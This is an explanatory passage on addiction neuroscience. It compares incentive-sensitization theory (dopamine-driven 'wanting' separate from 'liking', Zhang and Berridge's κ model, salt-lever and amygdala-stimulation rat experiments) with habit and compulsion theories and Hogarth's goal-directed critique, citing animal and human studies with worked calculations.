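1. Repeated drug use, with breaks in between, makes some individuals' dopamine systems respond more strongly to the drug and its cues. This is sensitization, the opposite of tolerance.
2. Sensitization lasts for months or years after the drug use stops.
3. Dopamine produces wanting, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. It does not produce liking, the pleasure of consuming the reward.

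If all this is true, drug cues should make vulnerable people want the drug more and more, and should keep triggering that wanting long after they quit, whether or not they still enjoy the drug. The wanting should come in bursts, when someone encounters a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug.

Researchers already knew about sensitization in the 1980s. The same dose of cocaine or amphetamine made rats run about more after repeated use, and the size of the effect depended on their genes, sex, hormones and past stress. But most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, thought dopamine caused pleasure. If so, sensitized users would enjoy each dose more and could get by on less, which doesn't seem like addiction. The theory became possible only after Berridge's taste experiments had shown that dopamine and pleasure were separate.

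### Liking without dopamine

Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, so an experimenter can run a liquid into a rat's mouth, film the rat and count these reactions. The rat does not have to work for the liquid or even approach it, so the test does not mix liking with wanting.

Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change the faces rats made when they tasted sugar, although Berridge had expected rats to like sugar less without dopamine. A toxin that destroyed almost all the dopamine connections to the striatum did not change them either. Some rats lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine there. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still made the usual liking faces when sugar water reached their tongues.

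The rats without dopamine gaped at a sweet taste after training turned them against it, and a drug that works through other chemicals made them like another sweet taste more. These faces are therefore more than a fixed reflex to sugar. It is harder to establish whether a rat feels pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks when he means reactions that an observer can measure, whether or not anyone feels them.

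*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that lowering dopamine's effects reduced how much people said they wanted more food or drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. The paper also argues that wanting normally follows reward value, and that most exceptions involve some interference with dopamine. Addictive drugs interfere with dopamine, so addiction could still be a case of wanting a drug more without liking it more.

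### The same memory with three times the pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the theory into a formula. When an animal meets a cue,

pull = κr + γV(next)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and γV(next) is the discounted value of whatever comes after. The new factor, κ (kappa), stands for the present state of the body and brain. If that state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger or sensitization raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it.

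Suppose someone has learned that a pipe goes with a drug reward of 1, and that nothing else of value follows. Before sensitization, κ is 1 and the pipe's pull is 1 × 1 = 1. If sensitization raises κ to 3, the pull becomes 3 × 1 = 3, although the learned reward is still 1. In the worked example of Redish's model, the drug's value reached 3 after about fifty uses, through changes in what the animal had learned. In the κ model, the user can predict exactly how good the drug will be and still feel drawn to the pipe three times as strongly as before.

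The blocking experiments with cocaine count against Redish's model but fit this one, because a rat can fully expect cocaine and still find its cue more and more attractive.

Zhang and colleagues give each kind of reward its own κ, so a shortage of salt makes salt cues attractive but not sugar cues. Sensitization mostly affects cues for the drug, though they allow that it can also affect cues for other rewards, as when people addicted to cocaine become unusually preoccupied with sex.

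In a test of the model, rats heard an early cue, then a late cue, and then got sugar. κ multiplies only the reward tied directly to a cue, and only the late cue comes right before the sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the early cue has a pull of 0.9 whatever κ is, while the late cue's pull rises from 1 to 3 as κ does. The model therefore predicts that sensitization will mainly boost the late cue's pull.

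Some of the rats received repeated large doses of amphetamine and then a month's break. Zhang and colleagues recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the brain's reward circuits. In the rats sensitized by the repeated doses, firing had shifted towards the late cue. A fresh dose of amphetamine had a similar effect, and the two together had the largest effect. This fits the prediction, but it is evidence about wanting only if these neurons signal wanting, as the researchers believe.

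### A repellent lever that became attractive

Hunger is a poor test of whether the body's state acts on a cue directly, because any adult rat has eaten while hungry and may have learned what food is worth in that state. Laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, so they have had no chance to learn what salt is worth in a shortage.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment with 12 rats. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson of the 1993 theory.) A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then water three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some stayed pressed against the far wall.

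The experimenters then injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of a salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and hardly approached the third one. None of them had ever tasted salt while short of it. Some days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost some of its appeal.

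The ordinary learning rule cannot explain this, because it requires practice that the rats did not need. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1 and salt would be worth 1 during a shortage. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rat would have to taste the salt seven times before the lever's value rose above zero. If no salt came, the value would rise towards zero but never pass it.

The animals had learned that the lever goes with a salty taste. An innate drive makes that taste good when the body lacks salt, and the drive could apply to the remembered taste as soon as the lever reminded them of it. This changed how attractive the lever was without changing the memory. Here a fixed reward system seems to have more control over learned goals than the learning rule alone would give it, because the drive can act without new experience. But a drug that acts on the same circuits might also change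 how attractive a cue is without new experience.

Multiplication can't turn a repellent cue into an attractive one, since multiplying −1 by a κ of 10 gives −10. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a second version of their formula that adds the logarithm of κ to the learned reward:

pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

If r is −1, κ is 10 and nothing follows, the pull is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. Adding also preserves the ranking of several cues. If a rat dislikes three strengths of salt water to different degrees, multiplying by a negative number would make the worst one the best, which isn't what usually happens when an animal's tastes change. Still, it is easier for modellers to choose between two formulas after seeing the result than to commit to one beforehand.

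The experiment is better evidence that wanting can differ from learned value than that it can differ from liking, because the rats made liking faces when they tasted salt during the shortage. Most had already begun making these faces at the lever. The experiment also tested responses to cues rather than planned actions. In some earlier experiments, rats short of salt did not return to actions that had once earned it until they had tasted it again while short of it.

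### Rats that went back to be shocked

Separating wanting from liking more sharply requires making an animal pursue something it dislikes. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, did this with an electrified rod. They made neurons light-sensitive in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and appetite. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated these neurons.

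Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, and many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They jerked back from the rod at each shock as the control rats did, but soon returned to sniff or even chew it. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats in that test climbed over it repeatedly. Rats that had been through this also worked to hear a sound associated with the shocks.

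In another test, the same laser stimulation could make a rat pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, or the reverse, depending on which reward it was paired with. By the fourth day, these rats chose the paired reward 87 percent of the time, while control rats split their choices about evenly.

Alternatively, the rats may have enjoyed the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment with more rats and examined this possibility. In one group they stimulated central amygdala neurons of all types, and in the other only those with D1 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor. Rats in both groups took about 14 shocks per session, while control rats took fewer than two.

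Nguyen and Berridge also gave 35 of the rats a chance to turn on the laser without any shock. Eleven never did, but they had taken about 14 shocks per session, only slightly fewer than the roughly 17 taken by the rats that did. With groups this small, a real difference could have been missed. It is more telling that no rat stayed near the rod without touching it, which would have given it the laser without a shock. A similar rod that came with the laser but gave no shock attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted controls. The shock seems to have added to the rod's attraction, which is hard to explain if the rats were just putting up with it to get the laser.

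But the rats may have wanted the rod without wanting the shocks. Nguyen and Berridge think this description is more accurate. It also makes the result less strange, since a person can be drawn to a pub without being drawn to what usually happens there.

The attraction depended on continued stimulation. When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off, the rats made less than a quarter as many contacts with the rod, and when they turned it back on, the rats returned to it. This supports the idea that a brain state can make an object more attractive without lastingly changing what the animal knows about it. The experiments show that wanting and liking can separate, but because laser stimulation of the amygdala differs from a drug habit, they leave open how often this happens in people who use drugs.

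### Cocaine that seemed like placebo

Some of the human evidence comes from experiments in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. Robinson and Berridge recount that on one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a very low dose of cocaine. The dose had no detectable effect on the heart or circulation, and the users felt nothing from it. They said that both buttons gave placebo and that they were trying them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was placebo, though they would not work for real placebo.

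Robinson and Berridge see this result as wanting without pleasure or even conscious desire. The users were certainly wrong about their own choices, but the result doesn't show that sensitization had increased their wanting. A low dose might have given the learning system a weak reward signal that the users couldn't feel, and ordinary learning could then explain the preference.

Berridge cites a related finding in people with no addiction. Thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly for them to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, although their reported mood did not change. The effect occurred only in thirsty people, which fits the idea that a cue can make a drink more attractive only when a relevant bodily state is already present. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments with hidden cues, so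 I would not rely much on this one.

### Ten years of drinking

According to the theory, wanting grows as addiction develops, so testing it requires following people over time. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King and colleagues, 2021) followed 190 light and heavy drinkers in Chicago. At the start, all were between 21 and 35 and none was dependent on alcohol. They drank the equivalent of about four or five drinks in one session and a placebo in another, without being told which was which. The researchers repeated both sessions after five and ten years.

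During each session, the drinkers rated how much they liked the drink's effect and how much they wanted more of the drink. King and colleagues subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings. After ten years, 39 of the 184 people they could still assess had an alcohol use disorder, and about half of those cases were mild.

Those 39 had liked alcohol more than the others from the beginning. Over the decade, their wanting showed a statistically clear rise compared with that of the other drinkers. Their liking stayed high, and King and colleagues describe it as stable. Robinson and Berridge cite the study as evidence that wanting can grow without liking growing too.

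Liking also rose compared with the other drinkers, about half as steeply as wanting, with a p-value of 0.104 in the text and 0.068 in a table. Both values are above the usual 0.05 threshold, but that doesn't show that liking stayed the same, especially with only 39 people in the group. A direct test of whether wanting rose more than liking would be more convincing. The ratings also measure conscious desire after drinking, whereas the theory is mainly about wanting triggered by cues beforehand.

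The study is stronger evidence against the idea that alcohol stops being enjoyable as a drinking problem develops, because people with the most symptoms still liked it. Wanting and liking can also rise together in daily life. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life* reviews studies in which drinkers rated both on their phones, and both ratings went up during bouts of heavy drinking.

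### Newer tests with bitter alcohol and brain scans

*Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* reports that alcohol cues strengthened animals' drinking even after experimenters made the alcohol bitter with quinine. Quinine spoils the taste but doesn't prevent intoxication, so the animals may still have liked the alcohol's effects.

The brain-imaging study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* found that activity in the nucleus accumbens when a food cue appeared differed between offers people went on to accept and offers they declined. When the juice came or failed to come, the strongest response was instead in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This pattern fits the idea that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, but the researchers did not ask anyone how much they liked the juice.

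### Is dopamine too low?

Several researchers think that addiction involves too little dopamine activity. Brain scans of people with addictions often show fewer available D2 receptors, another type of dopamine receptor, which might mean that ordinary rewards have less effect on them. Theories that explain addiction through withdrawal and a shifting baseline of reward use this finding.

Robinson and Berridge reply that years of dopamine surges from drug use may cause the brain to reduce its D2 receptors, so the reduction could be a result of addiction rather than its cause. Some studies find no reduction, and others find it in people whose reward circuits also respond unusually strongly to drug cues. The reward system could have low activity most of the time and still overreact to cues such as a pipe or a bottle.

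They also think a scanner is a bad place to look for sensitization, because nobody expects to get drugs there. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave cigarettes much until a long flight is nearly over. In one study, cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment showed heightened dopamine responses, but users in another study without the equipment did not. This explanation is reasonable, but it lets defenders of the theory blame any negative result on the setting. Scanning the same users with and without their equipment would be a fairer test.

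Opioids raise a different doubt about dopamine's role, since animals keep taking heroin after losing most of their dopamine. Robinson and Berridge answer that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by quieting neurons that normally suppress dopamine neurons, and that cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats. The heroin result may therefore be better evidence about what keeps an animal taking a drug than about what draws it to a cue. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes sensitization more broadly, to include stronger signals from the cortex to the striatum as well as extra dopamine. This makes the theory less dependent on one chemical but also less precise.

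### Does sensitization survive heavy use?

In early experiments on sensitization, experimenters either gave rats the drug or let them take it for only a few hours a day. Critics argued that rats that can take cocaine for six or more hours a day show more addiction-like behavior but lack the usual signs of sensitization. If so, the theory would fail in the animals that most resemble addicts.

Later experiments found the missing signs in such rats 30 days after the last dose. Robinson and Berridge conclude that tolerance can hide sensitization for a few weeks, until the tolerance fades. They add that people often take cocaine in binges with pauses between them, and that rats on a similar schedule show stronger sensitization and more signs of addiction than rats with constant access. These findings answer the objection fairly well for cocaine in rats.

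Robinson and Berridge cite a review that found compelling evidence of sensitized dopamine responses to stimulants in humans. Studies that compare addicted people with others are weaker evidence, because addicted people's reward systems may have reacted strongly to cues before they ever took a drug. The study of Chicago drinkers partly avoids this problem by testing the same people repeatedly, but it measured what they said, not their dopamine.

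### What if liking doesn't fall?

Some critics point out that many addicted people still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree, and they admit that a figure in their 1993 paper caused confusion by showing a decline in liking. The theory requires only that wanting grows more than liking, so it could apply both to a person who enjoys alcohol as much as ever and to one who no longer enjoys it.

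That is consistent with what they wrote in 1993, but it makes the theory harder to test with a single measurement, because a fall in liking would not prove it and high liking would not refute it. The result that would count against it is wanting and liking rising by similar amounts, which is why the uncertain rise in liking among the Chicago drinkers matters.

Persistence also depends on more than wanting. In the experiments by Pascoli and colleagues, mice that kept pressing for the stimulation despite shocks had worked no harder for it beforehand than mice that stopped. If effort is a fair measure of wanting, extra wanting did not explain the difference. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* similarly calls the theory useful but incomplete because it explains little about what normally restrains motivation. Robinson and Berridge accept that poor self-control can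 make addiction worse, but still regard excessive wanting as the main problem.

They compare that wanting to the hunger of a starving person, who can refuse food several times but may not manage it every time. Someone with a 99 percent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, has only about a 37 percent chance of resisting a hundred in a row. The man who told his sister he was finished with cocaine could have meant it and resisted many times before he went looking for a dealer.

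### Altered machinery first, value mismatch perhaps later

If the κ model is right, this man's learned value for cocaine may quite accurately reflect the reward it will bring, so the second premise of the argument for fixed rewards can still hold. The third premise fails because the drug has changed how strongly his reward system responds to drug cues. Incentive sensitization is therefore primarily a case of altered machinery, although it looks like value mismatch if we see only how hard he pursues a disappointing drug.

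Disappointing doses can correct a drug's learned value if it is too high. But if the value is already correct, a mediocre dose doesn't surprise the user, so he learns nothing from it that would make him want the drug less.

The argument also assumed that a learner pursues things according to their learned value. The rats that ran to the salt lever did not, though nothing was wrong with them. Predicting what an animal will pursue requires knowing both what it has learned and what state it is in.

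Value mismatch may still develop, because if dopamine carries the prediction error, a stronger dopamine response to each dose could also raise the drug's learned value. The κ model keeps learned values separate from the brain's present state, but real users keep taking the drug and learning from it while they become sensitized. When a drinker says she wants another drink, she may have learned too high a value for alcohol, her brain may be amplifying a correct value, or the value may be both too high and amplified.

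## Drug seeking as habit, compared with sensitized wanting

Redish's model and incentive sensitization both explain addiction by how strongly a drug attracts someone. Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at the University of Cambridge, think this attraction matters less as addiction develops. In their view, drug seeking can become a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of how much the person now values its result.

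Robinson and Berridge quote an anecdote about the psychologist Edwin Guthrie smoking out of habit. He was telling a visitor that the apple he had just eaten was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. Guthrie was so used to lighting up after eating that he had done it without noticing.

### A lever that stops being worth pressing

Suppose a rat has pressed a lever for food so often that it has stored a value of 10 for pressing it. A second lever earns something worth 3. The experimenter then makes the food worthless by letting the rat eat until it is full.

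A planner works out what pressing the first lever leads to and what that outcome is worth now. It calculates a value of 0 and switches to the second lever at once. A system that has stored only the number 10 has no record of where the number came from, so it cannot recompute it. The stored value falls only when the system presses the lever and gets less than predicted. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, each such press removes a tenth of the remaining value.

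| Presses since the food lost its worth | Planner's value | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 0 | 3.14 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.82 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.98 |

The rat that relies on the stored value presses twelve times for food it doesn't want before the second lever looks better. Its reward function correctly gives no reward for food on a full stomach, and its learning rule works as it should. This is the simplest form of value mismatch, and it results from relying on habit. As *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* explains, habits take less computation than planning but are less flexible.

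Habit theorists usually mean something even simpler, a direct link between a stimulus and a response. Reward strengthens the link, but the link contains no value. With either kind of habit, the food's current value has no effect until the rat has pressed and tried the food. Both kinds should weaken with experience, and the rat in the table has almost lost interest after 22 presses. If someone keeps seeking cocaine for years, either something else must be wrong with them or they must still be getting something from it.

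### From choice to habit to compulsion

Lüscher and colleagues, who include Everitt and Robbins, add a further stage to deal with this. At first, people seek a drug because they expect it to be good. With repetition, places and people associated with the drug begin to trigger the seeking directly. Most people can still suspend this habit when it starts to harm them. It becomes a compulsion when the prefrontal cortex can no longer hold it back or return control to planning, because of either the drug's effects or an earlier weakness. That would involve altered machinery as well as value mismatch.

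The theory is mainly about seeking a drug rather than taking it. Seeking is what people do to get the drug, such as asking around for a dealer. Taking is drinking, smoking or injecting it. Lüscher and colleagues think that taking may remain goal-directed, because it produces the drug's effect promptly and reliably. Seeking leads to the drug only after a delay and only some of the time, which makes it more likely to become a habit. To study the two separately, experimenters give rats a seeking lever that never delivers the drug itself. Pressing it gives access, after an unpredictable interval, to a second lever that delivers the drug.

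As drug seeking becomes a habit, control of it seems to shift from one part of the striatum to another. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, is important when animals first learn to take drugs. Planned seeking depends on the inner part of the dorsal striatum, and habitual seeking depends on the outer part, called the dorsolateral striatum. Once rats have sought cocaine for several weeks, blocking dopamine receptors in the dorsolateral striatum reduces their seeking, while blocking them in the nucleus accumbens does not. In rats that worked for alcohol, control took four to seven weeks to shift from the inner to the outer part.

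The ventral striatum remains involved after drug seeking becomes a habit. It influences dopamine neurons that project to slightly more dorsal areas, which influence further dopamine neurons, and so on in a spiral. David Belin and Everitt tested this connection in rats in 2008. They disabled the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, on one side of the brain and blocked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum on the other. Each rat still had one working copy of each region, but on opposite sides, so the two could not work together normally. Established cocaine seeking fell as much as it did when they blocked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum on both sides. The habit therefore still depended on the accumbens core, through which cues motivate behavior, and this makes it hard to distinguish sharply between habit and wanting.

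Brain scans of people show a similar pattern. Drug cues produce more activity in the ventral striatum of recreational drinkers and cannabis users, and more in the dorsal striatum of people with addictions. These studies compare different people, though, and don't follow anyone from one stage to the next.

### Working for a drug that has lost its worth

Outcome devaluation is the standard test for habit. Experimenters train an animal to work for a reward, then devalue the reward by letting the animal have its fill or by pairing the reward with sickness. They then measure how much the animal works when they withhold the reward, so that it cannot relearn from the devalued reward during the test. If it works less, it must have been acting on what it expected to get.

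Hogarth, a leading critic of habit theory, counts the evidence for it in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020). In four experiments, rats worked for a drug in some sessions and for food in others. They worked less for the food after it was spoiled, but not less for the drug after it was spoiled. In three more experiments, drug seeking was goal-directed at first and became habitual with long training. Food seeking can also become habitual this way, so only the first four experiments suggest that drugs are especially prone to form habits.

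The strongest evidence comes from rats whose cocaine seeking no longer responded to devaluation. Lüscher and colleagues recount that when experimenters silenced the dorsolateral striatum, these rats took the drug's value into account again. Apparently the rats could still plan, but the habit had been overriding that ability.

Drugs also seem to make unrelated behavior more habitual. In eight of the eleven experiments that Hogarth found, rats with a history of drug exposure kept working for food after it had lost its value. He reasonably questions how a habit of working for food would lead to drug addiction.

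Hogarth also has two broader objections. First, these habits mostly appear when a rat has only one lever to press. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had received cocaine could work for two different foods, and they worked less for the one that had been devalued. Second, the habits tend to disappear as soon as pressing delivers the devalued reward again. A stored value should fall gradually, so a sudden change suggests that planning has taken over. Outside the laboratory, people usually have alternatives, and drug seeking usually leads to the drug. Hogarth concludes that habits like these explain little of human addiction.

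### Seeking cocaine despite shocks

A habit that persists when the drug's value changes might still stop when it becomes painful. In 2004 Louk Vanderschuren and Everitt taught rats that a tone meant a shock, then played the tone while the rats were seeking cocaine. Rats with a short history of taking cocaine sought it less during the tone, but rats with a long history kept seeking it. The tone still reduced sugar seeking in rats with equally long experience of sugar. The rats with a long cocaine history could still learn fear, and the experimenters found no sign that cocaine had become more attractive to them.

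The tone sounded whatever the rats did, so they could not have prevented it by stopping. Later experiments punished drug seeking directly, with half of the rats' attempts ending in a mild shock instead of access to the drug. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, all the rats stopped if they had taken cocaine only briefly, but about a fifth persisted after long use. In a later experiment, reported in *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, 18 percent were highly compulsive.

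Several findings connect this persistence with habit. When experimenters punished rats for seeking alcohol, the rats that stopped no longer depended on dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, while the few that persisted still did. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* reports a link for cocaine as well, and notes that habit normally gives way to planning under punishment. In another experiment, part of the prefrontal cortex had become unusually inactive in rats that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. Stimulating it made them seek less cocaine, and silencing it in other rats made them seek more. But this region also affects pain, and the experimenters did not check whether the shocks had become more or less painful.

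A rat might also accept shocks because it values the drug highly. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both how much animals persisted despite punishment and how much they valued the drug, for example by how hard they would work for it. In eleven of these studies, animals that valued the drug more also persisted more. The mice of Pascoli and colleagues fit the other four studies better, since those that persisted had worked no harder beforehand than those that stopped.

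Those mice are hard for habit theory to explain too. Lüscher and colleagues accept that the stronger orbitofrontal connections in the persistent mice could reflect a goal-directed choice in which the mice overvalue the stimulation. They suggest that this kind of choice may belong to an early phase, before long drug use damages prefrontal control. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but it needs to be tested in animals that take a drug long enough to pass through both phases.

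### People who kept pressing for nothing

In 2016 Karen Ersche and colleagues tested 72 people addicted to cocaine and 53 people without an addiction. The volunteers learned which button to press for each of several pictures to earn points. After long training, some outcomes stopped earning points, but the cocaine users kept pressing for them more than the people without an addiction did.

In another task, volunteers learned to avoid shocks to either wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the wire from one wrist. The cocaine users were no more likely than the other volunteers to keep making the response that had prevented shocks to that wrist. A general tendency to form habits should have appeared in this task too. The cocaine users may instead have a tendency limited to rewards, which would be more relevant to drug seeking.

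Hogarth has a more mundane explanation for the first result, which is that the cocaine users also knew less about which pictures, buttons and outcomes went together. Someone who is bored or has misunderstood the instructions will press for worthless outcomes without having formed any habit. In 2020 he counted eleven devaluation tests in drug users. Only three supported habit theory, and in all three the users, or the more dependent users, knew less about the task. His later count, in *Motivated reasoning and scientific racism in compulsion theory of human addiction* (Hogarth, 2024), was three out of fifteen.

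Another test measures whether people use their knowledge of where each choice is likely to lead. Suppose choosing A leads to one pair of pictures 70 percent of the time, and choosing B leads to another pair 70 percent of the time. Someone chooses A, happens to reach the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A person who plans would choose B next time, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning picture, while a person who simply repeats winning choices would choose A again. *Disorders of compulsivity* (2014) found a bias toward repetition in people addicted to stimulants and in people who binge eat. But Hogarth counts only four supportive results in nine such comparisons, and none of the studies checked whether people had understood the task.

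Counting results is a crude method, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. More basically, laboratory tasks may not produce strong habits in anyone. Hogarth himself notes that researchers failed to reproduce in people the finding that long training makes food seeking habitual in rats. If a task barely creates habits, we cannot learn much from it about drug seeking that someone has practiced for ten years. This is a reason not to treat the negative results as a refutation of habit theory, but it also leaves the theory with little direct human evidence.

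### A correct plan and an overvalued habit

The man who deleted his dealer's number may know quite accurately how cocaine harms him. In *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2013) proposed a model in which he could know this and still have a habit that greatly overvalues the drug.

In their model, a brain makes decisions at several levels, from an abstract plan such as getting cocaine down to particular movements. Each level learns its own value for a course of action, and lower levels learn from the estimates of the levels above them. With food, all the levels end up agreeing. A drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, each time one level teaches the next. Put simply, the error at the lower level is

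δ = V(level above) + D − V(this level)

This error reaches zero only when the drug's value at the lower level is D higher than its value at the level above. The exaggeration therefore grows with each step down the hierarchy.

Suppose the man's highest level assigns 1 to the pleasure of cocaine and −2 to the harm, for a total of −1. If D is 0.5, the next level down learns a value of −0.5, the one below that learns 0, and the lowest learns 0.5. When he thinks it over, he rejects cocaine, but his most practiced responses still favor it. What he does depends on which level has control at that moment, which the values alone don't determine.

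The values stop growing once each level exceeds the one above by D. A rat that fully expects cocaine then has no error left to learn from, so the model allows blocking, which is an advantage over Redish's model. The lowest levels also take the longest to learn, which would explain why compulsion appears only after long use. The values could plausibly travel along the spiral of dopamine connections from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. But the model still relies on a dopamine surge, so the heroin findings are as hard for it to explain as for Redish's.

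The argument for fixed rewards assumed that a learner has a single value for each thing and that this value tracks reward. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, one person can have several values for the same drug. The value he reports can be correct while the one that guides his behavior is wrong, so asking him what the drug is worth to him would not reveal the problem.

### Choosing the drug on purpose

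Hogarth thinks that most human drug use can be explained without such a conflict between levels. On this view, people take drugs because they expect them to be worth it, and distress temporarily makes drugs seem much more valuable.

People with more severe dependence are willing to pay more for their drug and choose it over food more often. These choices also change with the drug's current value, more quickly than a habit should. Smokers who have just smoked, used a nicotine spray or read health warnings choose tobacco less, even when the experimenters deliver no tobacco or food during the test.

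In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco or chocolate, then smoked until they wanted no more. When the experimenters put some of them in a good mood, those smokers then chose tobacco less often, as expected. Smokers who reported feeling worse after a procedure meant to lower their mood chose tobacco more often, even though they had just smoked. In another experiment, drinkers heard a sad or cheerful statement before each choice between alcohol and food. The sad statements increased choices of alcohol among people who said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

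This is a fairly good fit for the man who wants to quit. He may sincerely prefer to live without cocaine, but on a bad day two weeks later, using it may seem worth the consequences. If cocaine does relieve his distress for an hour, what he expects from it in that hour may even be accurate.

The evidence that distress raises a drug's value is less consistent than the evidence that people choose drugs for their effects. Bad moods clearly affect people who use drugs to cope, but a sizable number of studies found no larger effect in people who were more dependent on alcohol. Many of the studies linking trauma or depression to dependence surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first. The laboratory task, in which students choose between points for alcohol and points for food, is also quite different from the behavior that habit theory is meant to explain. Withdrawal is another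 source of distress that can raise a drug's value.

### Habits that kept rats away from cocaine

If drug use makes behavior rigid, it should matter which behavior becomes rigid. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019) let thirsty rats choose between water and cocaine, and 24 of the 25 preferred water. To test whether this choice depended on thirst, the experimenters let the rats drink for an hour or two before the session. The rats still chose water, even though they were hardly thirsty any more.

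The experimenters then made water freely available between choices as well. In the first of these sessions, the rats still gave up cocaine for water about 65 percent of the time, and after about half of those choices they didn't drink the water. Their preference shifted gradually over nine such sessions, which alternated with sessions in which they were thirsty. By the last one, 88 percent of the rats preferred cocaine, so water had become the less valuable option for a rat that wasn't thirsty.

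To test whether this meant the rats had gone back to planning, Vandaele and colleagues made them thirsty again and added bitter quinine to the water. The rats drank less, and had stopped entirely by the end of the first session, but they still chose water more often than cocaine. They seem to have learned a rule, to choose water when thirsty and cocaine when not, without working out what the water was worth. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, found a similarly rigid preference for saccharin, a sweetener, over cocaine.

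The results from these rats count against two of Hogarth's objections. The rats chose between two levers and received what they chose, which are conditions in which habits are supposed to disappear. But the results also count against the idea that habits in general lead to addiction, because this habit protected the rats from cocaine. The rats had taken cocaine in only about ten sessions beforehand, and the experiment had no group without cocaine, so it can't show that the drug made them inflexible. A habit preserves what the animal already did, so something else has to explain why it began seeking the drug.

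### Is a drug habit a compulsion?

In *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (*Addiction Biology*, 2024), Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues accept that habits contribute to addiction, but don't think they amount to compulsions. They describe a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, also dependent on alcohol and gambling, who experienced his rituals and his cravings quite differently. He could postpone the rituals only for moments, because stopping was so unpleasant. His craving for alcohol came unexpectedly when something reminded him of it, and his craving to gamble usually came at six in the evening, when he used to be able to gamble online.

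Heinz and colleagues also object that shocks are immediate, while harms of addiction such as cirrhosis take years. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that the harm need not be immediate, because addicted people know about it and carry on. Many do, but they could be doing so by deliberate choice, if they care much more about tonight than about their livers in twenty years.

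Ersche defends a more modest version of habit theory than some. She estimates that 15 to 20 percent of drug users become addicted, and says most people can break their habits. She also concedes that habit may not be the only route to compulsion. Weak self-control can affect planned actions too, and using a drug when an unexpected chance comes up may be a goal-directed choice.

Hogarth makes the opposite criticism, that Heinz and colleagues conceded too much to habit theory. Drug users differ from other people in poverty, trauma and stress, and any of these could lower their scores on a tedious task. He compares blaming the scores on addiction, before ruling these out, to the racist use of intelligence tests. He also complains that Ersche's 2016 study entered drug history into its statistical model before stress and other confounding factors, and presumes that the reverse order would have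 eliminated the effect of drug use. But once all the same factors are in the model, the estimated effect of drug use is the same in either order, although the order changes how much of the difference is attributed to each factor. His complaint that the model left out people's knowledge of the task is more serious, because adding that factor could change the estimate.

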